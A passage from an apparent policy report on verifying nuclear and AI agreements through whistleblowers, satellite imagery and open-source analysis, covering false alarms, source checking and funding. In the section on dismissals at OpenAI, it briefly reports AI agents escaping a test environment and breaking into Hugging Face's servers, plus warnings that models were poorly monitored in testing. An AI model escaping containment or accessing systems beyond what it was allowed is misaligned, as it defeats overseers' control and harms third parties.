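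Albright's institute could check with satellite images whether the plant at Natanz existed, regardless of where the exiles got their information. But the lesson of the case depends heavily on their source. If people inside the program told them, the case shows that insiders can expose a hidden plant even in a repressive country. If a spy agency told them, it shows only that governments sometimes prefer to let someone else make an accusation, and an analyst who counted the exiles and the agency as two sources would be counting one source twice. Being right about Natanz also did not make the group reliable. In 2015 it made a false claim about a Tehran basement.

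The panel suggests that governments and such groups should probably be discreetly encouraged to cooperate if that makes their warnings more effective. This seems unwise for an AI agreement, because China would have good reason to dismiss every report from a Chinese engineer if it learned that American intelligence had written some of them.

### What AI whistleblower laws cover

Several laws now protect people who report on AI companies, though most of them were written for other purposes.

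| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over the employee or the problem |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence for this purpose | A suspected violation of law | Government officials in the United States, or a lawyer |
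| US securities whistleblower rules | People who report to the regulator | Violations of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| EU whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Staff, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public |

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against these employees or to use contracts to silence them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who knew only that a training run had exceeded a treaty's compute threshold would have trouble showing that it posed such a risk. California's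 older and broader whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of federal law to a public agency, so it would help more if Congress had written the threshold into federal law.

European law comes closer to what a compute limit would need. The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute. An employee could therefore report an undeclared model under an existing rule. However, the act does not apply to AI systems used only for military or national security purposes, which would worry a rival government most.

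None of the American laws in the table protects an employee who reports to an international inspectorate or confides in a civil-society group. European law allows people to go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, but a private tip to a satellite analyst would probably not qualify. An AI agreement would have to add its own inspectorate to the list of permitted recipients, much as Rotblat proposed.

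A verification system for AI agreements might also have to pay people who report violations. Wasil and colleagues cite the SEC's program, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received a total of $83 million after a $415 million settlement. A government that broke an AI agreement might never pay a fine, so the rewards would need another source of funding.

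### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how unclear the rules for talking to outsiders can be. In July 2026 a group of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

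OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). The company gave few details. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, which they deny.

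In their published account, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak was the technical contact for METR while OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang's case involved an executive's email, which she had permission to use for recruiting. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

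Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on October 29 about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". The word "apparent" is fair because the public evidence doesn't establish what the three shared or whether OpenAI's policies allowed it.

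SB 53 might not have protected the three former employees even if their account is entirely right. METR and Redwood Research are not on the law's list of recipients, and the three do not say they were reporting a violation of law. They worry that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That is plausible, because employees will probably talk less if they don't know which conversations could get them fired.

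The lawmakers' letter also contains a better example of a problem that insiders can report but satellite images and securities filings would not reveal. Citing the *New York Times*, it says that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

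### Would anyone talk?

Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With n such people, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>n</sup>

If each person who knew of a violation had an independent 0.1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 63 percent among 1,000 people and 5 percent among 50. A government planning a violation would therefore try to keep the group small, as Wasil and colleagues expect. Fear would also lower everyone's chance of reporting at the same time, which may be why the huge staff of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, stayed quiet.

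In some ways, insider reporting looks more promising for AI than for nuclear weapons. Many thousands of people work on large models, they change employers often, and some speak publicly about their own companies. The three researchers say that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Signing a petition is much safer than revealing a secret, but the signatures suggest that many of these employees feel some of the wider loyalty Rotblat hoped for.

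Rotblat's suggestions for watching colleagues would work less well for AI. He wanted scientists' organizations to keep a register of experts and note when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing. AI researchers constantly do both for commercial reasons, so the register would mostly flag people who had joined a company that keeps its methods secret.

Few employees see a whole project, either. A technician may know that 50,000 chips have been running for three weeks without knowing what they are training. A researcher may know the method but not the total compute, and an accountant may see only the bill. Companies have good reasons to restrict information further, since spies and thieves want their models. Free Press Journal notes that the firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Security measures that stop people from copying a model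 also make it harder for an honest employee to collect evidence.

The risks are far greater in an authoritarian state. Under Chinese law, giving state secrets to foreigners can bring life imprisonment or, in the gravest cases, death. Rotblat argued that citizen reporting could work even in countries like Saddam Hussein's Iraq if nearly every country joined the treaty. A government that refused to join would look guilty and face sanctions, while one that joined would have to accept international monitoring offices to which its citizens could report. He added that a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. But in an agreement between the United States and China, neither could easily isolate the other, and the United States would probably receive far fewer reports from Chinese employees than China could gather from American newspapers.

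### Checking a claim without exposing the source

Checking whether a leaked document is authentic can reveal who supplied it. In 2017 a reporter at *The Intercept* showed American officials a copy of a secret report to find out whether it was real. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed it. Investigators found that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the outlet from her work computer. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

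A civil-society group can check some claims without contacting the company. Suppose an engineer says that 50,000 H100s at a registered cloud data center spent three weeks on a forbidden training run. At half their peak 8-bit speed, or about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, the chips could have done about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A run of that size is therefore possible, but a claim of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would be about 11 times too high. The chips and their supporting equipment would need roughly 60 MW of IT power, which analysts could compare with the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. They could avoid drawing attention to one building by using archived images or buying new ones of a whole region.

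If the images support the claim, the group can publish only what they show, as if it had found the site on its own. This protects the source, but readers can't judge how the group came to look there. The group should at least say that it also used confidential information. It also has to leave out any detail that only a few people knew. A company may give different employees slightly different versions of the same document, so an exact quotation can identify the source.

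Anonymous reports pose another difficulty. Rotblat would have ignored them, to discourage hoaxes and deter governments from flooding the system with false reports. But many insiders will speak only anonymously. A reasonable compromise is for a trusted intermediary to know the source's identity and confirm where they work, without telling anyone else who they are. *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* suggests borrowing from the International Criminal Court, which accepts information from individuals and private groups, investigates only if it finds a reasonable basis, and has a unit to protect witnesses.

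Outside evidence would never be enough to confirm the engineer's main claim, that the run took place. Inspectors could check the data center's records, but the owner might infer from a sudden visit to one site that somebody had talked. Inspectors could hide the reason for the visit by going to several other sites in the same week. Wasil and colleagues propose regular interviews with all staff, because an employer might block other ways of reaching a verifier. These interviews would also help conceal the tip, since the employer could not tell which conversation had mattered. Without inspectors who could do this, a group that received such a tip would have to publish an accusation it couldn't prove or keep quiet about a violation that might be real.

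## False alarms, missed detections and retracted claims

A group that publishes an accusation it can't prove risks a false alarm, which is a report of a forbidden or hidden activity that doesn't exist. If it keeps quiet about a real violation, the violation may go unreported, which is a missed detection. Analysts can also make a wrong dismissal, where they see evidence of a real violation but conclude that the activity is innocent. This can do more harm than never noticing the site, because other people may stop looking.

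### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an analyst examines 1,000 candidate sites, two of which are secret plants. The analyst recognizes 90 percent of the plants and wrongly flags 5 percent of the innocent sites. On average, this produces 1.8 correct alarms and 49.9 false ones. The analyst judges 95 percent of the sites correctly, but about 50 of every 52 alarms are false because so few of the sites are secret plants.

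More checks help a lot. The table assumes that other analysts re-examine only the flagged sites, with the same error rates and independent mistakes.

| Checks passed | Real plants still flagged | Innocent sites still flagged | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5 percent |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 39 percent |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 92 percent |

Analysts also wrongly dismiss more real plants with each check, from 10 percent after one to 27 percent after three. Independent checks are hard to achieve, since an odd-looking roof may mislead everyone who studies the same blurry image.

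### The cotton mill at Hasakah

IAEA experts wrongly suspected that a factory near Al Hasakah, in northeastern Syria, was a uranium centrifuge plant. *Uranium Enrichment Program in Syria?* (Hibbs, 2011) traces the suspicion to two sources. In 2006, a Kuwaiti media report claimed that relatives of President Bashar al-Assad were doing secret nuclear work there, but this was never confirmed. From 2009, IAEA experts thought aerial photographs of the site resembled the plans for a centrifuge plant that Libya had intended to build. The suspicion was not absurd, because the IAEA was already investigating Syria over the building that Israel had bombed in 2007.

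Lewis published the site's coordinates in October 2011 in *Hasaka Spinning Factory* (2011), a post on his blog, Arms Control Wonk. He thought the site was most likely a textile factory and asked readers whether they agreed. He said he could be wrong, because Syria might have built it for a nuclear program and converted it after the Israeli raid. Arms Control Wonk's *Hasaka Spinning Factory Revisited* (2011) added two Arabic news stories that a student had found. According to them, the company dated from 1976 and its East German machines from 1983. By then nobody disputed that the factory made textiles, but people still disagreed about what Syria had built it for.

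One reader noticed that the site had no high-voltage lines. Both a spinning mill and a centrifuge plant would need them, so their absence didn't favor either explanation. But Lewis wondered whether the lines were underground, and remarked that this would be an excellent sign of concealment. People who already suspect a site can easily read missing evidence as proof of guilt.

An inspection would not have cleared the factory. Hibbs expected inspectors to find nothing even if the allegation was true, because Syria would have removed any evidence. The way to resolve the question was to establish when the factory was built.

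Paul-Anton Krüger, a reporter for the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, found manufacturers' logos in photographs on the factory's website and started making calls. These led him to Jürgen Grobe, the head of an engineering company in Chemnitz, who said, "I built that thing!" Grobe had been the chief engineer from 1981 until April 1984, and he described the layout before Krüger sent him a satellite image. Lewis then found an American Landsat image from May 1984. It was very coarse, but he matched the river and roads to a current picture and showed that the factory was already there.

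According to Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011), Khan's first documented approach to a foreign customer was in January 1984, almost three years after Grobe started building. The allegation was wrong, and the evidence against it is unusually good because the engineer's memory and the satellite image were independent. Lewis suggested that the two plants might look alike because Libya's was designed to resemble a textile factory.

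He also thought the Associated Press had been right to publish the allegation, because it was already influencing officials in private. In 2005 American officials had wrongly expected a North Korean nuclear test, partly because of talk about a reviewing stand for spectators. The stand didn't exist, but the claim never appeared in an official briefing, so nobody checked it properly. This is a good argument for publishing a rumor that officials already believe, but a much weaker one for publishing a suspicion that only one analyst holds.

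Other misidentifications took less work to correct. Hibbs recalls that in 2009 several websites speculated that a building in Myanmar was a reactor, although the IAEA had already confirmed that it was a machine shop. In Defense One, Zegart mentions amateurs who mistook a livestock pen for an Indian nuclear test site and the round foundation of a hotel for the start of a nuclear facility.

### Interested sources and recycled numbers

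In 2015, an Iranian exile group accused Maritan of hiding a nuclear facility under its Tehran office. The group was trying to derail the nuclear negotiations, which was a reason to check the claim carefully, though the same group had been right about Natanz. Lewis's team found that no known Iranian site used lead doors, so the group's photograph of one would have proved very little even if it had been genuine. Lewis still wrote only that the site "probably does not house a secret centrifuge facility".

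Researchers with no ulterior motive can do as much damage as those with one if they rely on a bad source. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a professor at Georgetown University, and his students suggested that China might have up to 3,000 nuclear weapons hidden in tunnels. The tunnels were real, but most estimates put China's arsenal at no more than a few hundred warheads. The study led to congressional hearings, and Pentagon officials spent time rechecking estimates that had been right.

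Karber cited several Chinese blog posts. Lewis's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) traced their account of China's plutonium and uranium production to a single 1995 post on Usenet, an early internet discussion system. The post's anonymous author called himself Ma Tuowen, which is Chinese for Mark Twain. He was responding to another user's summary of an article in the Hong Kong magazine *The Trend*, and had not read the article himself.

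Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists went to Hong Kong and found the magazine. *The Sources of Karber's Sources* (Kulacki 2011) shows that the magazine's figures closely resemble those in a 1986 article by an American naval officer, Bradley Hahn. Hahn estimated that 44 percent of China's weapons were bombs, 34 percent were strategic missiles, 20 percent were tactical missiles and 2 percent were mines. The magazine gave 40, 34, 25 and 1 percent. The apparent Chinese leak was probably an old American estimate that had passed through a magazine, a discussion board and some blogs.

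Analysts could reject the 3,000 figure without knowing where it came from. In *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, Kristensen calculated that such an arsenal would need 9 to 12 tons of plutonium. China had about 1.8 tons, enough in theory for 450 to 600 warheads. His own estimate was 240 warheads. The next year, the head of US Strategic Command put the arsenal at "several hundred", Kristensen reported in *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal*.

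The study's estimate was wrong by a wide margin. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) puts the stockpile at about 600 warheads, even after years of rapid expansion. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes the Pentagon's similar figure, in the "low 600s through 2024". But high estimates kept appearing. In 2012 a retired Russian general, Victor Yesin, estimated 1,600 to 1,800 warheads. Lewis wrote on Arms Control Wonk (2012) that this estimate, too, seemed to go back to the Usenet post, in which case it was not independent evidence for a larger stockpile.

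### Kumchang-ri and Natanz

Governments have better satellites and spies, but they raise false alarms too. In 1998 American intelligence grew suspicious of a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, some people thought the amount of soil removed meant the site could hide a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, and nearby dams and a pipeline might have been for cooling. Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, was more skeptical. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, he pointed out that the country put many kinds of facilities underground. He thought intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence policy, and he urged an inspection.

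North Korea first demanded $300 million for access but settled for food aid. After the inspection it received 600,000 tons, worth about the same amount. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States insisted that it gave the food strictly for humanitarian reasons.

In May 1999 a team of 14 Americans spent two days at the site, crossing and recrossing the tunnels. They found mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The State Department's report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), concluded that the site did not "at present" violate North Korea's 1994 agreement with the United States. But Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) reports that, according to the department's spokesman, the work had not reached the stage where equipment would be expected.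 The alarm about a nuclear plant was therefore false, but the visit could not show what North Korea had meant to put there.

In March 2026, the IAEA initially missed damage to Iran's Natanz nuclear site from American and Israeli strikes. On March 2 its director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was "no indication" that the strikes had hit any nuclear installation. Iran's ambassador said they had hit Natanz, a claim that was correct even though Iran had an obvious interest in the matter. The next day the IAEA confirmed from newer satellite images that the entrance buildings of the underground plant were damaged, according to TRT World's *IAEA reverses stance, confirms damage at Iran's Natanz nuclear site* (2026). The agency had no inspectors in the country at the time. Grossi's wording was literally defensible, but many people hear "no indication of damage" as "no damage".

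### The Syrian reactor

Doubts about the official account of the building that Israel bombed in 2007 lasted for years. Robert Kelley, a nuclear expert at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued that analysts had ignored or misread important features in the satellite images and had not followed up a nearby site with many of the same features. Criticizing the evidence was reasonable, since even the IAEA said only that the building was "very likely" a reactor, but people who denied that it was a reactor were wrong.

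The evidence is now much stronger. Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, reported on a confidential IAEA document from September. Excavation had uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor, and Syria's new government had told the agency about a store of nuclear material. Inspectors found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal there, including 55 tons of fuel rods, roughly one full load for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. The IAEA also listed a plant that had made the fuel. Inspectors reached the uranium almost 19 years after the raid, and only because the government that had hidden it had fallen.

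Missing equipment was good evidence against the Maritan claim. In Syria, the missing cooling tower was misleading because the builders had put the cooling equipment underground. Analysts can use a missing signature to dismiss a claim only if the builder could not have hidden it. Better images might also have kept people from mistaking China's missile silos for wind turbines.

### Mistakes about AI

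The best-documented errors in monitoring AI so far concern quantities, partly because no agreement yet makes a hidden data center illegal. When Epoch AI's researchers first applied their cooling model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI explains that they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove far more heat per fan. The researchers caught the error by comparing the result with a physical limit, much as Kristensen did when he rejected the figure of 3,000 warheads. It isn't clear that Epoch AI ever published the 1.5 GW figure.

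In another error, Epoch AI double-counted Oracle chips, which it removed from its count on April 15, 2026. The extra chips amounted to 1 million H100e, nearly as much as all of Colossus 2, and had no named owner. Someone checking a chip register would have been looking for just such a large, undeclared stock of chips.

The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a South China Morning Post story, compared the Chinese government's figure for the country's AI computing power, 1,882 exaFLOPS, with China's share of the Top500 supercomputer ranking. China has stopped submitting its best machines to the Top500, which also uses a more demanding kind of calculation. Further down, the story states that the two figures aren't directly comparable, and that the official one would shrink to between 120 and 230 exaFLOPS by the ranking's standard. That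 conversion alone cuts the ratio to between about 380 and 730.

The headline was wrong because the Top500 does not estimate China's AI compute. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), the official figure counts 16-bit operations, so it is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. Zakaria had estimated that the chips inside China were equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s, a difference of around 6 percent. The earlier official figure of 1.59 million petaFLOP per second probably also counted 16-bit operations.

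A rough check would also have shown that the headline was wrong. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Six thousand times that amount would be about 300 times the world's total.

Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi of SemiAnalysis report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own estimate is more than 24 GW.

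### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

The dispute over DeepSeek's chips remains unresolved, although some of the figures conflict less than they seem to.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 chips | DeepSeek | Chips used for one training run |
| 10,000 A100s | DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng | One cluster of older chips |
| 50,000 chips | SemiAnalysis, January 2025 | Several Nvidia models, shared with a hedge fund |
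| 20,000 "H-equivalent" cards | Leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting | Total computing power, in a loosely defined unit |
| 16,000 chips | The same transcript | Huawei chips allotted to DeepSeek |

DeepSeek could have trained V3 on 2,048 chips while owning 50,000, since a company can easily own many more chips than it uses for one model. V3's reported 2.788 million chip-hours come to 57 days on 2,048 chips, a plausible length for a single run. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* treated the two chip counts as if one undermined the other.

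Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, was probably wrong when he said on television that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believed that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer, had access to about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and many H20s, a much weaker chip made for China. If there were 30,000 H20s, each about 15 percent as fast as an H100, the fleet would total 50,000 chips but equal only 24,500 H100s, about half the computing power Wang claimed. heise online's *DeepSeek* suggested that he had confused the chip models, and Patel and colleagues also said that their count was not the same as his.

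Patel and colleagues' count, which includes 10,000 H100s, is still contested. The United States did not allow Nvidia to sell H100s to China, so DeepSeek having that many would suggest smuggling unless it was using chips abroad. Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* found no evidence that DeepSeek had obtained smuggled H100s. Patel and colleagues referred readers who wanted more detail to their paid model, so most people could not check the count.

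New evidence came in July 2026, when a transcript of Liang's meeting with investors spread online. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), puts DeepSeek's computing power at 20,000 H-equivalent cards. 李 and 温 (2026) reported in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had confirmed the transcript was authentic, but that DeepSeek had not answered their questions. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* that the company paused its next funding round after the leak, which is consistent with the transcript being real.

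The 20,000 figure is close to the 24,500 calculated from SemiAnalysis's count, but Liang was speaking 16 months later, and DeepSeek could have bought many more chips by then. He was also raising money, which gave him a reason to stress how few chips the company had. The figure therefore doesn't confirm either side's claim.

Liang also described the 16,000 Huawei chips as equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer ones. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, found this ratio reasonable for serving users. For training the most advanced models, he estimated that one Nvidia chip does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips, so the same fleet would equal only 1,600 to 2,000 Nvidia chips. An analyst could therefore badly overestimate the fleet's training capacity from an honest statement about serving users.

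### What a false alarm would cost

Acting on an alarm makes sense when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the alarm is right, B is the benefit of acting on a real violation, and C is the harm from acting on a false alarm. With the 3.5 percent chance from the earlier example, B has to be about 28 times C to justify acting. After a second independent check, B needs to be only about 1.5 times C.

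The harm a false alarm does depends heavily on how someone responds to it. Asking a company privately about a strange building does little harm, so even a weak suspicion may justify it. A public accusation against a government could lead it to restrict access, make accusations of its own or leave the agreement. If Israel had bombed the suspected site at Hasakah as it bombed the reactor, it would have hit a cotton mill.

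False alarms also use up inspections. If an AI agreement allowed seven a year, the number the United States wanted for nuclear tests in 1963, checking 52 alarms would take more than seven years. If two of the 52 were real sites, inspectors who picked seven at random would have only a 25 percent chance of visiting at least one of them in the first year. Zegart worries that intelligence agencies could become "verifiers of last resort" who are kept busy checking outsiders' mistakes. A cheating government could make this worse by planting false clues elsewhere.

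Some false accusations about AI would be much harder to disprove than the one about Hasakah. A new satellite image could show that a supposed 1.5 GW data center was far smaller. But it couldn't disprove a false claim that a company carried out a forbidden training run last spring, because the building would look the same whether or not the run took place. The company could offer its logs, but that would reveal what its customers had been doing, and its accusers could still say it had altered the records. Analysts should therefore demand stronger evidence for claims about how an owner used its chips than for claims about how many it has.

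Waiting for more evidence has a cost too, since a training run may be over within days.

### Confidence, review and corrections

When researchers state how confident they are, readers can tell a firm finding from a guess. Numbers are better than words like "probably" because people can score them later. If 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates really are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, about one in five should fall outside that range. A higher share would mean that its researchers are overconfident, and a lower one that they are too cautious. But hedges often disappear once a story spreads. Kristensen collected headlines about Karber's study, including one that said China was "hiding up to 3,000 nuclear warheads in secret tunnels", and warned that people would remember them.

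Publishing a method helps others find mistakes, but it can also show the monitored party what to hide. David Schmerler, a member of Lewis's team, used objects in a North Korean photograph to measure a nuclear device and find the building it was in. The next photograph of a warhead showed it in an otherwise empty room. Nobody outside North Korea knows whether his work prompted the change. An AI monitoring group could reasonably publish its formulas and error rates but withhold clues that an owner could easily remove.

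Review works best when it includes someone likely to disagree. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Research in the Internet Age*, Karber's team cited neither the Singapore student who had copied the Usenet post nor Lewis's criticism of it. One call to Lewis would probably have exposed the problem before publication. Correcting the story afterward was much harder. By Lewis's account, the *Washington Post*, which had reported on the study, would not print letters from him or Kulacki.

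A good correction makes clear what was wrong and by how much. Epoch AI's note about the Oracle chips did both, so anyone who had used the old total could adjust it. Karber was less clear about his mistake. Kulacki (2011) noticed in *Prof. Karber Adjusts His Report on China’s Nuclear Arsenal* that Karber had replaced his graph of total warheads with one showing yearly production. Lewis complained that the new version made it harder to see where the numbers came from.

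Even accurate research can put the people who appear in it at risk. The Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American foundation, has worked with open-source analysts on this and other ethical questions. In the Maritan case, Lewis's team used social media and a location app to find a man who had visited the office, then confirmed his identity from details such as his hobbies, marital status and photograph. He helped clear an Iranian company, but a suspicious government might still have punished him for talking to American researchers.

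Readers who want to help can also put themselves in danger. While researching Hasakah, Lewis found that a truck with a mounted machine gun had followed two Western filmmakers around the area in 2009, and he told his readers never to try anything similar. A group that asks the public about a suspicious data center should tell people to send what they already know and stay away from the site.

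## Funding, access to imagery and ties to governments

Even an analyst who makes no mistakes may face doubts about whose interests the work serves. Independence means freedom from people with a stake in the result, and it depends on who pays for the research, who supplies the data, and who chooses the targets. A group can be independent in one of these ways and not in another. For example, it might refuse all government money but buy its images from a company whose largest customer is a government.

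### When the MacArthur Foundation left

A few foundations pay for most nuclear research outside government. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from the MacArthur Foundation. The $47 million paid for advocacy and public education as well as research, so satellite analysts received only part of it. The US government was spending $63.4 billion a year on its nuclear forces, over 1,300 times the private total.

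In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would leave the nuclear field after a final $30 million in grants. Its goal had been to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. The board no longer saw a "line of sight" to that goal, according to *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* by the Arms Control Association, a MacArthur grantee. The board was right about the goal, but counting the material is useful even if the stockpiles remain. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, which publishes the main public inventory, started with a MacArthur grant.

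Toma expected a fairly small gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, because a newer funder, Longview Philanthropy, planned to give around $10 million. But new money doesn't necessarily go to the same groups, and some of MacArthur's grantees had few other large donors. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) examined ten "anchor" organizations that the foundation had tried to leave in a stable position. Nearly half had found some replacement money, and most worried about whether they could carry on as before. A few grantees in another part of the program said that women and people of color who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, partly because money was short.

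When one foundation pays for a third of a field, a change in its priorities can end good work, and researchers who fear such a change have a reason to study what their funder cares about. MacArthur didn't have to interfere with anyone's findings to have these effects.

### Who can withhold the pictures

Governments are often the largest buyers of commercial satellite images. Suppliers vet their customers' skills and intentions, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* by Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian. An established institute therefore gets images more easily than a newcomer.

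The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, showed how quickly access to imagery can disappear. In its first days, news organizations used commercial satellite images to report a deadly strike on American troops in Kuwait before the Pentagon gave details. The images also showed that the United States had probably carried out a strike on a school that killed 175 people, which the Pentagon at first disputed. Many of the images came from Planet Labs, a San Francisco company with more than 200 satellites, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026).

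On March 6 Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states and nearby areas by four days. Five days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. On April 4 it stopped supplying any images of the region taken since March 9. Planet told customers that the US government had asked all suppliers to do this, according to *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026). Vantor, a competitor, said the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own rules.

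Planet reopened about 250,000 of the images in early July, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026). But *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (Militarnyi, 2026), which summarizes a November *New York Times* opinion piece, describes access as only partly restored.

The US government could have ordered the 2026 restrictions on satellite images. Since 1992 American satellite operators have needed a license that lets the government block images for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. The government has never formally used this power because it has had easier ways to get the same result. In October 2001 the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. In 2026 the government only had to ask, since few companies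 want to refuse their largest customer.

Keeping Iran from using the images to choose targets was a legitimate aim, but it does not fully explain the restriction. Sam Lair, who works at the same center as Lewis, told CJR that a two-week delay would have solved the targeting problem. He guessed that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassment, though nobody has shown that it did. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other suppliers quickly offered images of the same places, which, if true, means the hold obstructed journalists more than Iran.

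Reporters found other sources of imagery. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the *Washington Post* started with 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. The newspaper documented damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Images from an interested party can evidently be good evidence when another source can confirm them. They may still be incomplete, since the reporters found ten damaged structures in older Planet images that did not appear in Iran's.

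The United States can also influence access to European images. In July the Council of the European Union (2026) agreed to an American request to delay Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of one area by 24 hours. Geoawesome, a mapping website, identifies the area as part of the Sea of Oman and points out that the delay was not a blackout. Kelevitch argues that Gulf states buying their own satellites are only changing which foreign governments they depend on. The United Arab Emirates, for example, built its radar satellites with a Finnish company that must follow European export rules.

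AI monitors have the same problem. Epoch AI has published images from the Sentinel satellites and from Airbus, the European aerospace company, so an American hold on imagery would not automatically cut it off. But the Federation of American Scientists followed a data center at Ajman, in one of the Gulf states covered by Planet's March delay. A 14-day delay would hardly affect the tracking of construction, but a hold of several months would, since Colossus 2 roughly quadrupled its IT power between January and June 2026.

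Monitoring many sites is also expensive. Airbus charges a few hundred dollars for an image. Epoch AI's database had grown to 99 sites by late 2026. At $300 an image, one picture of each site every month would cost about $356,000 a year, which a foundation can afford but a hobbyist can't.

### The selective gaze

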